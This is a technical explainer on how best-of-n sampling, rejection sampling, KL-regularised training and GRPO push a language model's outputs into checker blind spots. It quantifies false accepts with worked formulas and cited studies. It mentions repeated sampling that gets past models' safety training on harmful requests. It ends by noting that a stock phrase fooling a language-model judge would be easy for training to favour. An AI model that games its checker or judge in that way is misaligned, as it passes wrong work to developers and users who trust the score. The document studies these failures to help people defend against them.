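For checkers that give a score, the higher false-positive rate of stronger models may depend largely on where the developer sets the pass mark. Iyengar compared wrong answers from the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, using 19 reward models, which are models trained to score outputs. At a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. Iyengar then reset the pass mark for each language model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, and the larger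 model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, which is no better than chance. Apparently the larger model's answers score higher whether they are right or wrong. But Iyengar compared only two language models from one family, and resetting the mark requires labeled answers from each. Unit tests have no pass mark to adjust, so developers have to measure their false-positive rate again for each new model.

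The false-positive rate f can also change with difficulty when the model stays the same. Iyengar found that a language model that judged software patches was more lenient on easier issues. A judge that is stricter on hard prompts weakens the Bayes effect, but f would have to fall roughly in proportion to c to cancel it.

### How exponential curves add up to a power law

A prompt whose first pass comes after hundreds of draws would be a curiosity if few such prompts existed. In practice, large sampling budgets keep reaching new ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that for Gemma-2B on CodeContests, coverage rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. For most of the models and tasks it covered, the logarithm of coverage approximately followed a power law in the number of samples:

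−ln(coverage) ≈ A · n^(−r)

When coverage is high, the left side is close to the fraction of problems still unsolved. A power law is surprising because the chance that all n samples are wrong on any one problem is (1 − c)^n, which falls exponentially. At c = 10%, that chance is 35% after ten samples and less than 0.003% after a hundred.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed that the power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure after n samples is exactly 1/(n + 1), which is 9% after ten samples and still 1% after a hundred. Each problem's failure rate falls exponentially, but the average increasingly depends on the few problems with very small c.

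Their theorem covers other distributions. Suppose that, close to zero, the density of success rates across problems behaves like

density(c) ≈ K · c^(r−1)

Then, for large n,

−ln(coverage) ≈ K · Γ(r) · n^(−r)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The problems still unsolved after n samples are mostly those with c below about 1/n, and the fraction of such problems shrinks as n^(−r). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in coverage implies a density of this shape.

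They checked this on 128 MATH problems with the Pythia models and on 159 harmful requests in a study of repeated attempts to get past models' safety training. The curve for each problem or request was exponential, and most of the averages followed power laws. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception because every request succeeded within the sampling budget. With no group of near-impossible requests, its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

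Combining this density with a constant f shows how suspect a late pass is. For large n, among prompts whose first pass comes on draw n,

false share ≈ nf / (r + nf)

When r = 1, this is the same as the averaged formula from *Mining or Synthesis?*. A smaller r means more prompts are nearly impossible, so late passes are less trustworthy. With f = 1% and r = 0.5, about 17% of first passes on draw 10 are false, rising to 67% on draw 100 and 95% on draw 1,000.

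The assumption that f is constant matters most when the first pass comes after very many draws. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that the public tests passed no wrong programs on most tasks but a large fraction of them on a few. A task with f = 20% usually yields a pass, right or wrong, within a few draws, so its first pass rarely comes as late as draw 1,000. A very long wait therefore suggests strict tests as well as a hard task. False accepts from badly tested tasks tend to come after short or moderate waits, so the false share of first passes need not keep rising toward 100% as the wait grows.

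### Training data made of whatever passes

Developers often build training sets by drawing many outputs and keeping those that pass, a method called rejection sampling. The share of kept examples that are wrong depends on how the developer selects them. In the two-type example above, if a developer draws the same number of outputs for every task and keeps all that pass, about 16% of the set is wrong, regardless of how many outputs are drawn per task. Easy tasks contribute most of the examples, which lowers the share that are wrong.

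A developer who instead keeps sampling until each task has one passing output gets a set that is 28% wrong. Hard tasks now supply 42% of the examples, up from 22%. Weighting tasks equally keeps easy ones from dominating the set, but it also gives more weight to the tasks where a passing output is most likely to be wrong. Where coverage follows a power law, each increase in the sampling budget adds a few more of these hard tasks.

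Stroebl and colleagues suggested that weak models paired with imperfect checkers cannot produce data good enough to train competitive reasoning models, but they did not test this. The training results in *Mining or Synthesis?* give it only mixed support. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 21.7% on five mathematics benchmarks after training with two attempts per problem and 20.7% with sixteen, while Qwen3-4B rose from 56.7% to 57.8%. With the Llama model's training set fixed at 5,000 pairs, accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% for every number of attempts. The paper describes a decline at sixteen attempts in these runs, but its figures don't show one.

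The researchers also gave the checker a blind spot by changing 20% of the answer keys to "0". The noise hit rate, which measures how often the model produced a solution matching a false key, was 28.1% with sixteen attempts and 4.3% with two. Yet after four rounds of training, the sixteen-attempt model scored 19.1% and the two-attempt model 12.7%. The researchers attribute the two-attempt model's low score to a shortage of training pairs. More attempts led to more false accepts, but the extra data more than made up for them here.

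The proposed remedy limits the search instead of filtering its results more strictly. The model makes two attempts at a problem. If both fail, it receives a failed attempt and the correct answer, and writes a corrected solution. The solution enters the training set only if the model can get the same answer again from the reasoning with the final answer removed. This method scored 22.2% on the Llama model and 57.5% on Qwen3-4B, about the same as the best results from ordinary sampling, with a fraction of the computation needed for sixteen attempts.

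That method needs an answer key, which most coding tasks lack. A developer without one could record how many draws each example took and send the late passes to a stricter checker. Discarding the late passes is simpler but wasteful. In the two-type example, 37% of passing programs on hard tasks are correct, and these are the set's only correct examples of those tasks.

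## How common can a rare output become within a KL budget?

Best-of-n can return a blind-spot output only if the base policy samples one, so it makes such outputs at most n times as common. Training changes the policy's probabilities, so this limit doesn't apply. Developers usually restrain training with a KL budget or a KL penalty, and how well this protects against blind-spot outputs depends on how much KL divergence it takes to move the policy's outputs into a blind spot.

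### The cheapest route into a blind spot

Suppose an output from the base policy falls in the blind spot with probability b, and an output from the new policy does so with probability q. The KL divergence then splits into the cost of moving probability into the blind spot and the cost of any reshuffling inside or outside it:

KL = q · ln(q/b) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − b)] + q · KL(inside) + (1 − q) · KL(outside)

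KL(inside) compares the two policies' relative probabilities among blind-spot outputs, and KL(outside) does the same for all other outputs. Neither can be negative, and both are zero when the new policy scales each group up or down as a whole. The first two terms are therefore the least that any policy can spend to reach q. In nats, they come to:

| Share in the blind spot afterwards (q) | b = 1 in 1,000 | b = 1 in a million | b = 1 in a billion |
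|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.082 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 6.21 | 9.67 |
| 90% | 5.89 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| 100% | 6.91 | 13.8 | 20.7 |

Finding a blind spot that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many samples, but shifting all of a policy's outputs into it takes only 6.9 more nats of KL. The first increases take especially little. Raising a one-in-a-thousand blind spot tenfold, to 1% of outputs, takes 0.014 nats, which would be hard to notice on a training plot.

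A developer has to solve the equation numerically to find the largest q that a budget of K nats allows. There is only one solution above b, because the KL divergence keeps rising as q moves away from b. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same equation for a different problem, in which the worst case is a shift in how the environment behaves.

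A simpler bound is often good enough. Expanding the logarithms turns the cost into

q · ln(1/b) + (1 − q) · ln[1/(1 − b)] − H(q)

where H(q) = −q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative and H(q) is at most ln 2, so any policy within the budget satisfies

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/b)

With a KL budget of one nat, this simple bound limits a one-in-a-thousand blind spot to at most 25% of outputs and a one-in-a-million one to at most 12%. The exact limits are 22% and 9.5%. For b = 0.001, the simple bound is useless above about 6.2 nats, where it passes 100%.

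All of these figures are worst cases. Training on a pass/fail reward also makes correct outputs that pass more likely, so it doesn't specifically favor the lowest-KL shift into the blind spot unless nothing else passes, as on the impossible prompt.

No finite KL budget can make a policy produce an output that the base policy never produces, because the logarithm of the probability ratio would be infinite. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves the matching result for training. If the base policy never succeeds on a prompt, the best policy under a KL penalty is the base policy itself. These limits offer little protection from blind spots, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. Even with b = 10⁻²⁰, moving all of the policy's probability into the blind spot takes only 46 nats.

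The same problem arises when the base policy is a model trained to imitate someone trustworthy. The person may never do a certain thing, but a model that is uncertain about the person has to give it some probability, so a policy that does it can still have a finite KL divergence from the model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL constraint to a Bayesian predictive model of a trusted policy does not reliably control an advanced agent. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result is "plausibly relevant in practice", but acknowledged that the systems of the time were too weak to show the exact failure.

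### How much KL does best-of-n spend?

Papers that compare best-of-n with training often take its KL divergence from a formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking outputs by score. Let u be the fraction of base outputs that score lower than a given output. If no two outputs tie and each is very unlikely, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy, and the best of n draws has density n · u^(n−1). Averaged over the outputs best-of-n chooses, the logarithm of that density is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

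Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. The true divergence is therefore ln 2 − H(1/2^n), which cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It rounds to 0.69 at both n = 10 and n = 1,000, while the formula gives 1.40 and 5.9 respectively.

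The formula fails here because extra draws mostly repeat outputs that the developer already has. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no output has probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Their proof assumes that every output has a different score, so it doesn't apply to a pass/fail checker, which gives all passing outputs the same score. The bound therefore doesn't justify using the formula for code checked this way, even though a long program usually has a tiny probability.

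With a pass/fail checker, every model behaves like the two-output example, because picking at random among passing outputs leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Let P = 1 − (1 − s)^n be the chance that at least one of n draws passes. If the developer returns a random failing output when nothing passes, the divergence is exactly

KL = P · ln(P/s) + (1 − P) · ln[(1 − P)/(1 − s)]

As n grows, this levels off at ln(1/s). For the three invented prompts at n = 10,000, the formula gives 8.2 nats every time, but the true values are quite different:

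| Prompt | Pass rate (s) | Formula | True KL | Returned outputs in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20.1% | 8.2 | 1.6 | 0.5% |
| Hard | 0.2% | 8.2 | 6.2 | 50% |
| Impossible | 0.1% | 8.2 | 6.9 | almost 100% |

If a developer keeps drawing until an output passes, the KL divergence is exactly ln(1/s), as Beirami and colleagues also proved. This is the logarithm of the average number of draws, 1/s. They also give an estimate that doesn't require knowing s. If the first pass comes on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1) nats. A pass on the first draw gives zero nats and a pass on the fourth gives 1.83, and the average over many runs converges to the true divergence.

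Applying the formula to a pass/fail checker overstates the KL divergence of best-of-n. The overestimate becomes dangerous if a developer then uses it as the KL budget for a training run. On the easy prompt, 8.2 nats would be more than enough to move every output into the blind spot.

### The same budget can carry very different risks

Even with the corrected formula, comparing policies by KL can be misleading. On the easy prompt, best-of-10,000 has a KL of 1.6 nats and returns a false accept 0.5% of the time, but another policy with the same KL could return one 32% of the time.

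The gap is wider for rarer outputs. Suppose a developer takes the highest-scoring of 100 samples, using a score that ranks all outputs without ties. This uses 3.6 nats and can raise an output's probability from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. With the same 3.6 nats, another policy could produce that output about 31% of the time, roughly 306,000 times its base rate.

Best-of-100 and the worst-case policy both satisfy the budget because KL divergence averages the log-ratio over everything the new policy produces. Best-of-100 shifts probability toward higher-scoring outputs in general and never makes any output more than 100 times as likely, while the worst-case policy uses the whole budget to make one target more likely. A developer who finds best-of-100 acceptable therefore cannot conclude that a trained model with the same KL divergence is acceptable too.

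### When a small KL figure is an average

Training runs usually report KL divergence as an average over prompts. Suppose b is 0.001 on every prompt, and training moves all outputs into the blind spot on 1% of the prompts and doesn't change the rest. The KL divergence is 6.91 nats on each affected prompt, but the average over all prompts is only 0.07 nats.

The average KL does limit the overall error rate. Binary KL is convex, so it rises faster and faster as q moves away from b, and a policy gets the most blind-spot outputs per nat by spreading them evenly across prompts. An average of 0.07 nats allows at most 2.9% of all outputs to fall in the blind spot. In the example with 1% of prompts fully captured, the overall rate is 1.1%. But the average places almost no limit on the error rate for any single prompt, and someone who relies on the answer to a captured prompt gets a wrong answer every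 time.

An average also covers only the kinds of prompt that went into it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses *Pinsker's inequality*, which limits the change in any pass/fail rate to the square root of half the KL divergence. For 0.07 nats the limit is 19 percentage points, much looser than the 2.9% above because Pinsker's inequality ignores how rare the behavior originally was. The paper's training penalty applied in one prompt setting, and the paper notes that the small KL values logged there don't limit the rate of unsafe answers in plain chat. A large change to a model's weights can add almost no measured KL if it hardly affects outputs on the training prompts, whatever its effect on outputs elsewhere.

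One response is to give each example its own KL budget. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) argues for this in fine-tuning, with tight budgets on high-risk examples and looser ones on the rest. With separate budgets, a model can't use KL left over from a thousand prompts to make a large change on one where the checker errs. However, someone has to identify the high-risk examples, and a prompt where the checker has an undiscovered blind spot may look ordinary.

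Quoting KL per token also hides large shifts, especially in long answers, because the per-token figures add up. At 0.001 nats per token, a 10,000-token answer has a total KL of 10 nats, more than enough to move all of the model's answers into a blind spot that originally held one in a thousand. The shift can also be concentrated in a few tokens. If the choice of algorithm in a program's first line decides whether the program falls in the blind spot, a few tokens there can account for all of the KL.

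When a model acts in steps, small changes in its actions can add up to harm through their effects on the environment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a policy that doses insulin for diabetes patients in simulation. Its proxy reward counted the cost of the insulin, so training made slightly smaller doses more likely. The policy stayed close to the base policy at each step, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost every penalty on the choice of action at each step fails to guarantee that the true reward improves. They recommend comparing *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. This is the same as comparing action choices for a chatbot that gives a single response to a prompt, but the two can differ for an agent that uses tools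 over many turns.

### Limiting the ratio itself

If the danger is that one output becomes hundreds of thousands of times as likely, a developer can limit that ratio directly. Another option is *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the ratio instead of its logarithm:

χ²(new ‖ base) = average of new(y)/base(y) over the new policy's outputs, minus 1

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) on the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n, or 49.3 at n = 100. To raise a blind spot from b to q, a policy must spend at least (q − b)²/[b(1 − b)], which again follows from scaling the two groups as a whole. So best-of-100 fits within three different limits: 3.6 nats of KL, a chi-squared divergence of 49.3, and a largest ratio of 100. These limits allow very different worst cases:

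| Base rate (b) | KL of 3.6 nats | Chi-squared of 49.3 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 62% | 22% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 31% | 0.70% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a billion | 20% | 0.02% | 0.00001% |

If a blind spot becomes a thousand times rarer, the worst case becomes a thousand times smaller under the ratio limit. Under the chi-squared limit, it becomes about 32 times smaller, because the limit on q shrinks with the square root of b. Under the KL limit, it only falls from 62% to 31%. Shrinking a blind spot with better tests therefore gives much more protection when the developer also limits the ratio.

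Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a decision rule called a *quantilizer* around the ratio limit. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, explains that picking from the top 10% can incur at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and from the top 1% at most 100 times. This holds for any cost, even one nobody has thought of, because no action becomes more than 10 or 100 times as likely. Among strategies with that cost limit, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility.

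Sampling outputs until one passes a checker is a form of quantilization. The top fraction is the pass rate s, so the ratio is 1/s, which is 500 on the hard prompt.

A ratio limit restricts rare correct answers as much as rare wrong ones. With a limit of 10 on the hard prompt, correct answers can rise from 0.1% to at most 1%. Even if the blind spot also reaches its maximum of 1%, at least 98% of outputs still fail the checker. Raising correct answers to 50% requires a limit of at least 500, which also allows the blind spot to reach 50%. The limit is most useful on prompts like the easy one, where the model doesn't need a large ratio to get the answer right.

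Measuring the ratio relative to outputs that have already passed doesn't avoid this. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies selection by score after a filter meant to block unsafe outputs. It separates *contamination*, the unsafe outputs that get through the filter, from *amplification*, the extra concentration on them that selection causes. Limiting how far selection can concentrate on particular outputs reduces only amplification. Even without selection, the unsafe share is still the share among outputs that pass the filter, and the corresponding share for a checker on the hard prompt would be 50%.

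MIRI notes that quantilizers also depend heavily on the base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. Ratios multiply from step to step, so a strict limit at each step can be loose overall. A limit of 1.02 per token allows a ratio of about 20,000 over 500 tokens. A limit on whole outputs is also hard to enforce in training, because it has to hold for every possible output, including those nobody has sampled. Best-of-n is easier to trust here because its ratio can never exceed n.

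Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated control tasks and games with flawed proxy rewards. The quantilizers imitated the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy. They achieved a higher true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy in all three tasks. Picking from the top 1% also clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to move forward, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than this baseline in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The Video Pinball result is disappointing because that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey suggests that errors in learning from a finite set of demonstrations may explain the gap between theory and practice.

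### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty restricts large increases in an output's probability more than a KL penalty does, but less than a strict ratio limit. An output that has become 500 times as likely counts as ln 500, or 6.2, in the KL average and as 500 in the chi-squared average. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the chi-squared penalty as growing exponentially with the log-ratio, while the KL penalty grows linearly.

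They also proved a guarantee for the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the base policy's outputs, and measure each reward's improvement over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved. For a pass/fail checker, this guarantee gets weaker as the invented prompts get harder. On the easy prompt, passing and being correct have a correlation of 0.997. If a policy returns only passing outputs, in the same proportions as the base policy, the theorem guarantees that at least 94% of them are correct, and the actual figure is 99.5%. On the hard prompt, the correlation is 0.71, and the theorem guarantees at least 29%, while the actual figure is 50%. The theorem guarantees nothing on the impossible prompt, where no output is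 correct and the correlation is undefined.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings, training with five random seeds for each. One setting was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which a language model trains on a score learned from people's preferences. In that setting, a larger reward model served as the gold reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16. With the best penalty strength for each method, the model reached 16.81 under KL and 16.94 under chi-squared. This difference is only weak evidence that chi-squared is better, because the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, but the chi-squared results were more stable.

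The results depended more on which distributions the penalty compared than on which divergence it used. In the glucose simulation, the base policy scored −72.6 (all scores are in thousands). Penalizing divergence in each choice of action gave −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with chi-squared, both slightly worse than the base policy. Penalizing divergence in the situations and actions that the policy reached gave −48.9 and −47.6, respectively.

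To get those better results, Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network, a *discriminator*, because occupancy measures have no simple formula. The discriminator estimated how far the policy had moved from the base policy, and they had to keep updating it as the policy changed. They also reported each method at its best penalty strength, which a developer can identify only with a gold reward. The theorem suggests a strength based on r, but estimating r also requires a gold reward.

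For single responses from a language model, a developer can compute the ratios from the token probabilities and needs no discriminator. Sampling is still a problem, because a few very large ratios can dominate the chi-squared average. The penalty is strongest on the outputs with these ratios, which are also the ones a small batch is most likely to miss. Suppose a policy puts 0.1% of its outputs in a one-in-a-million blind spot. Those outputs are 1,000 times as likely as before and add about 1 to the chi-squared divergence, but a batch of 100 samples contains none of them 90% of the time.

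## What does KL-regularized training on a pass/fail reward converge to?

For a pass/fail reward, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence has a simple exact form, and its false share on each prompt equals the base policy's. This optimum is usually not the worst case that a KL budget allows.

### The exact optimum

Suppose the base policy passes with probability s and the new policy with probability μ. As with a blind spot, part of the KL divergence comes from reshuffling outputs among the passes or among the fails. The rest is the cost of changing the pass rate:

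μ · ln(μ/s) + (1 − μ) · ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − s)]

The expected reward is just μ, so reshuffling costs KL and earns nothing. The best policy therefore does no reshuffling, and every passing output keeps its base probability relative to every other passing output. Only μ is left to choose, and setting the derivative of μ − β · KL to zero gives

μ/(1 − μ) = exp(1/β) · s/(1 − s)

Training converges to the *tilted policy*, which multiplies each output's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the total to 1. With a pass/fail reward, this multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives both formulas. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the general formula for the tilted policy to work on control theory in the 2000s that language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

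For the three invented prompts, the tilted policy puts these shares of its outputs in the blind spot:

| β | Odds of passing multiplied by | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.32% | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.48% | 11% | 13% |
| 0.145 | 989 | 0.50% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.50% | 49% | 96% |

On the impossible prompt, lowering β from 0.21 to 0.11 raises the blind spot's share of outputs from 10% to 90%. The share reaches half at β = 1/ln[(1 − s)/s]. This threshold changes only logarithmically with s, so rarity gives little protection. A one-in-a-million blind spot has its threshold at β = 0.072, half the value for a one-in-a-thousand blind spot.

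On the easy prompt, correct passes outnumber false accepts 200 to 1. Both grow by the same factor, so the blind spot never exceeds 0.5%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports that the optimal policy tends to concentrate its probability when the penalty is weak and valid answers earn equal rewards. Preserving base ratios has this effect whenever the base policy strongly favors some passing outputs, which helps on the easy prompt because the base policy favors correct ones there.

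Preserving ratios isn't special to KL. A chi-squared penalty also makes reshuffling costly, so its optimum has the same property.

### One beta, many prompts

The effect of a given β depends heavily on the base policy's pass rate. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% pass rate takes a β of 0.23 if the base policy passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. He suggests thinking in terms of a target pass rate, which is easier to interpret than β.

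Setting a target pass rate for each prompt could be dangerous, though. With β = 0.28, the easy prompt reaches a 90% pass rate while the impossible one stays at 3.4%. Reaching 90% on both would require a much lower β on the impossible prompt and would move 90% of its outputs into the blind spot. A single moderate β has little effect on prompts where passes are rare, whether those passes are right or wrong.

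The false share across a set of prompts can also rise while staying the same on each one. If the training set contains the three invented prompts in equal numbers, 1.5% of the base policy's passing outputs are wrong. This rises to 7.2% at β = 0.28 and approaches 50% as β approaches zero, because all three prompts then contribute the same number of passing outputs. A developer who tracks only the pooled figure could mistake this rise for a change within individual prompts.

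As β approaches zero, the tilted policy approaches the base policy restricted to passing outputs. Sampling from the base policy until an output passes gives exactly this distribution, so training with a weak KL penalty and sampling without a limit ideally lead to the same result.

If β is exactly zero, though, Dymetman points out that every policy that always passes earns the maximum reward, so the objective is the same for all of them. A policy that always writes the same false accept gets the same score as one that is always correct. A tiny β makes their scores differ only slightly. On the easy prompt, moving every output into the blind spot requires 5.3 nats more KL than restricting the policy to passing outputs in their base ratios. At β = 0.001, the extra KL lowers the objective by 0.0053, about as much as losing half a percentage point of pass rate.

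### What GRPO adds

GRPO rescales the reward before training on it. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzed what this does when the trainer knows the current policy's pass rate p exactly. The advantages are then

pass: √[(1 − p)/p]  fail: −√[p/(1 − p)]

When a prompt's pass rate p is 0.5, GRPO assigns an advantage of 1 to a pass and −1 to a fail. At p = 0.001, the advantages are 31.6 and −0.03, so a rare pass gets about 32 times the weight of a pass at p = 0.5, whether it is a correct answer or a false accept.

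Mroueh then followed the pass rate over repeated rounds of training. In each round, the trainer computes advantages from the previous round's pass rate and finds the exact best policy for them, with a KL penalty toward the original base policy. The answer is again a tilted policy. The reward gap of 1 between passing and failing becomes 1/√[p(1 − p)], which gives the recursion

p_n/(1 − p_n) = [s/(1 − s)] · exp( 1 / (β · √[p_(n−1) · (1 − p_(n−1)) + ε]) )

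where p_0 = s and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gap is never much below 2, so GRPO tilts about as hard as plain reward training would at half the β, or harder. On rare passes it tilts far harder. With β = 0.5 on the impossible prompt, plain tilting leaves 0.73% of outputs in the blind spot, while one round of the recursion puts nearly all of them there.

A *fixed point* is a pass rate that the recursion maps to itself. Mroueh proved that every fixed point is higher than the base pass rate, as long as the base rate is strictly between 0 and 1. This is because the exponential is always greater than 1, so each round's odds exceed the base odds.

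Mroueh describes this as amplifying the probability of success, but "success" means passing the checker, so on the impossible prompt the same theorem guarantees that wrong answers become more common. Each round multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so in this idealized GRPO the share of passes that are false stays at 0.5%, 50% and 100% on the three prompts.

The recursion doesn't always converge. Some settings have several fixed points, almost always including one near 100%, and Mroueh's proof of convergence applies only near a fixed point where the update is not too steep. Mroueh found that the recursion diverged with β = 5 and a base pass rate of 0.1%. For ε = 10⁻⁵, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 35%, then to 0.15%, 14%, 0.18% and 10%. When the pass rate is low, passes get a huge weight, so the next update raises the pass rate sharply. The higher pass rate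 shrinks that weight, and the KL penalty then pulls the policy almost all the way back.

Mroueh's analysis leaves out *clipping*, which caps the objective's gain from changing an output's probability in a single update. If each round could raise an output's probability by at most 20%, a 500-fold increase would take about 34 rounds. The analysis also assumes that the model can represent any policy and that each round finds the exact optimum.

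### Eight samples instead of infinitely many

In practice, GRPO estimates the true pass rate p as k/G, where k is the number of passes among the G samples in a group. On the impossible prompt, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a pass, and the other 99.2% contribute nothing.

When a group of eight contains a pass, the estimated pass rate is usually 1/8, which is 125 times the true value. The pass then has an advantage of 2.65, instead of the 31.6 it would have at the true pass rate. The gap between the advantages of a pass and a failure is 3.02, so dividing by the standard deviation roughly triples the signal. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same factor of nearly 3 for groups of eight, and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128. An advantage of 31.6 requires one pass in a group of about a thousand samples.

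*Where Groups Split* (2026) proves that when every sample in a group fails, the advantages are zero no matter what factor the trainer multiplies them by, because every reward equals the group average. Even at a pass rate of 5%, every sample gets the same reward in 66% of groups of eight.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the exact size of the update from a finite group. It equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average gradient directions of its passing and failing outputs:

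update = [√(k(G − k))/G] · (average direction of passes − average direction of fails)

For a simple policy with one adjustable number per prompt, they averaged this over random groups and compared the result with that of an infinitely large group. At a pass rate of 5%, a group of eight samples gives 54% of the ideal update on average, and reaching 95% of the ideal update takes 69 samples. The same calculation at a pass rate of 0.1% gives 8% for a group of eight, and reaching 95% would take more than 2,500 samples.

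For rare passes, the average update is roughly s · √(G − 1), compared with √s in Mroueh's recursion. Making a blind spot a hundred times rarer therefore shrinks the average update toward it a hundredfold in small groups, but only tenfold in the recursion. Small groups protect against rare blind spots much more than the recursion implies, but they slow the discovery of rare correct answers just as much.

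On the impossible prompt, the first pass takes about 125 groups of eight samples on average. Until then, only updates from other prompts can change the pass rate. While the pass rate stays the same, the chance of finding the blind spot depends on the total number of samples, not the group size.

Other ways of handling the baseline have the same limitation. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) describes how to estimate the best achievable value of the objective by sampling from the base policy. On the impossible prompt at β = 0.1, that value is 0.31, but an estimate from eight samples is 0 if none pass and 0.79 if one does.

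Bay and Yearick also estimated how often groups are unanimous, and so give no signal, on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems with measured success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of problems would give no signal in groups of eight, and 17% in groups of 64. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples replacements. This avoids wasted updates, but it also means that a group from an impossible prompt enters training only if it contains a false accept.

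Mroueh trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on grade-school mathematics problems with groups of 16 and β = 0.1. Its average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but the rate hardly changed on questions with a measured base rate of zero. Mroueh takes this as confirmation, because the recursion stays at zero when it starts there.

But he measured each rate from 50 samples, and a question with a true rate of 1% would show no successes 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the recursion sends even a tiny positive rate to nearly 100%. So a shortage of sampled passes explains the lack of movement at least as well as the recursion does. The test questions were also not in the training data, whereas the recursion describes prompts the model trains on.

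### What inheritance requires

The trained policy has the same false share as the base policy on each prompt if all passing outputs get equal reward, β is positive, the model can adjust each output's probability separately, and training reaches the exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the false share can rise or fall.

Ordinary gradient steps may not reach the optimum. If a policy has one adjustable score per output and is trained in very small steps with no KL penalty, the gradient for a passing output's score is proportional to the output's current probability, so the scores of more common passing outputs rise faster. Suppose a correct program has probability 0.1%, a single false accept has 0.2%, and thousands of much rarer outputs fail. The tilted policy would keep the false accept's share of passing outputs at 67%, but gradient ascent raises it above 99.9% by the time 90%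 of outputs pass. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, that share would fall from 33% to below 0.1%.

A KL penalty opposes this drift but may not stop it. Dymetman found that a toy model capable of representing the ideal policy still collapsed onto a few passing outputs when he trained it from the base policy with a small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty must be carefully tuned to counteract it.

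Some models cannot represent the tilted policy. In another of Dymetman's toy experiments, the outputs were sequences of three tokens, and the checker passed those whose first and last tokens matched. In the model, each token's probability depended only on the previous token, so the model could not match the first and last tokens while varying the middle one freely. At β = 0.2, 97% of its outputs were the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, just one of those sequences made up 97%. The ideal policy would have given about 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences whose middle token differs from the other two.

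The model had settled on the passing outputs that were easiest to produce reliably. A stock phrase that fools a language-model judge is probably easier to produce reliably than a long correct proof, so where such a phrase exists, the share of passing outputs that are wrong would rise.

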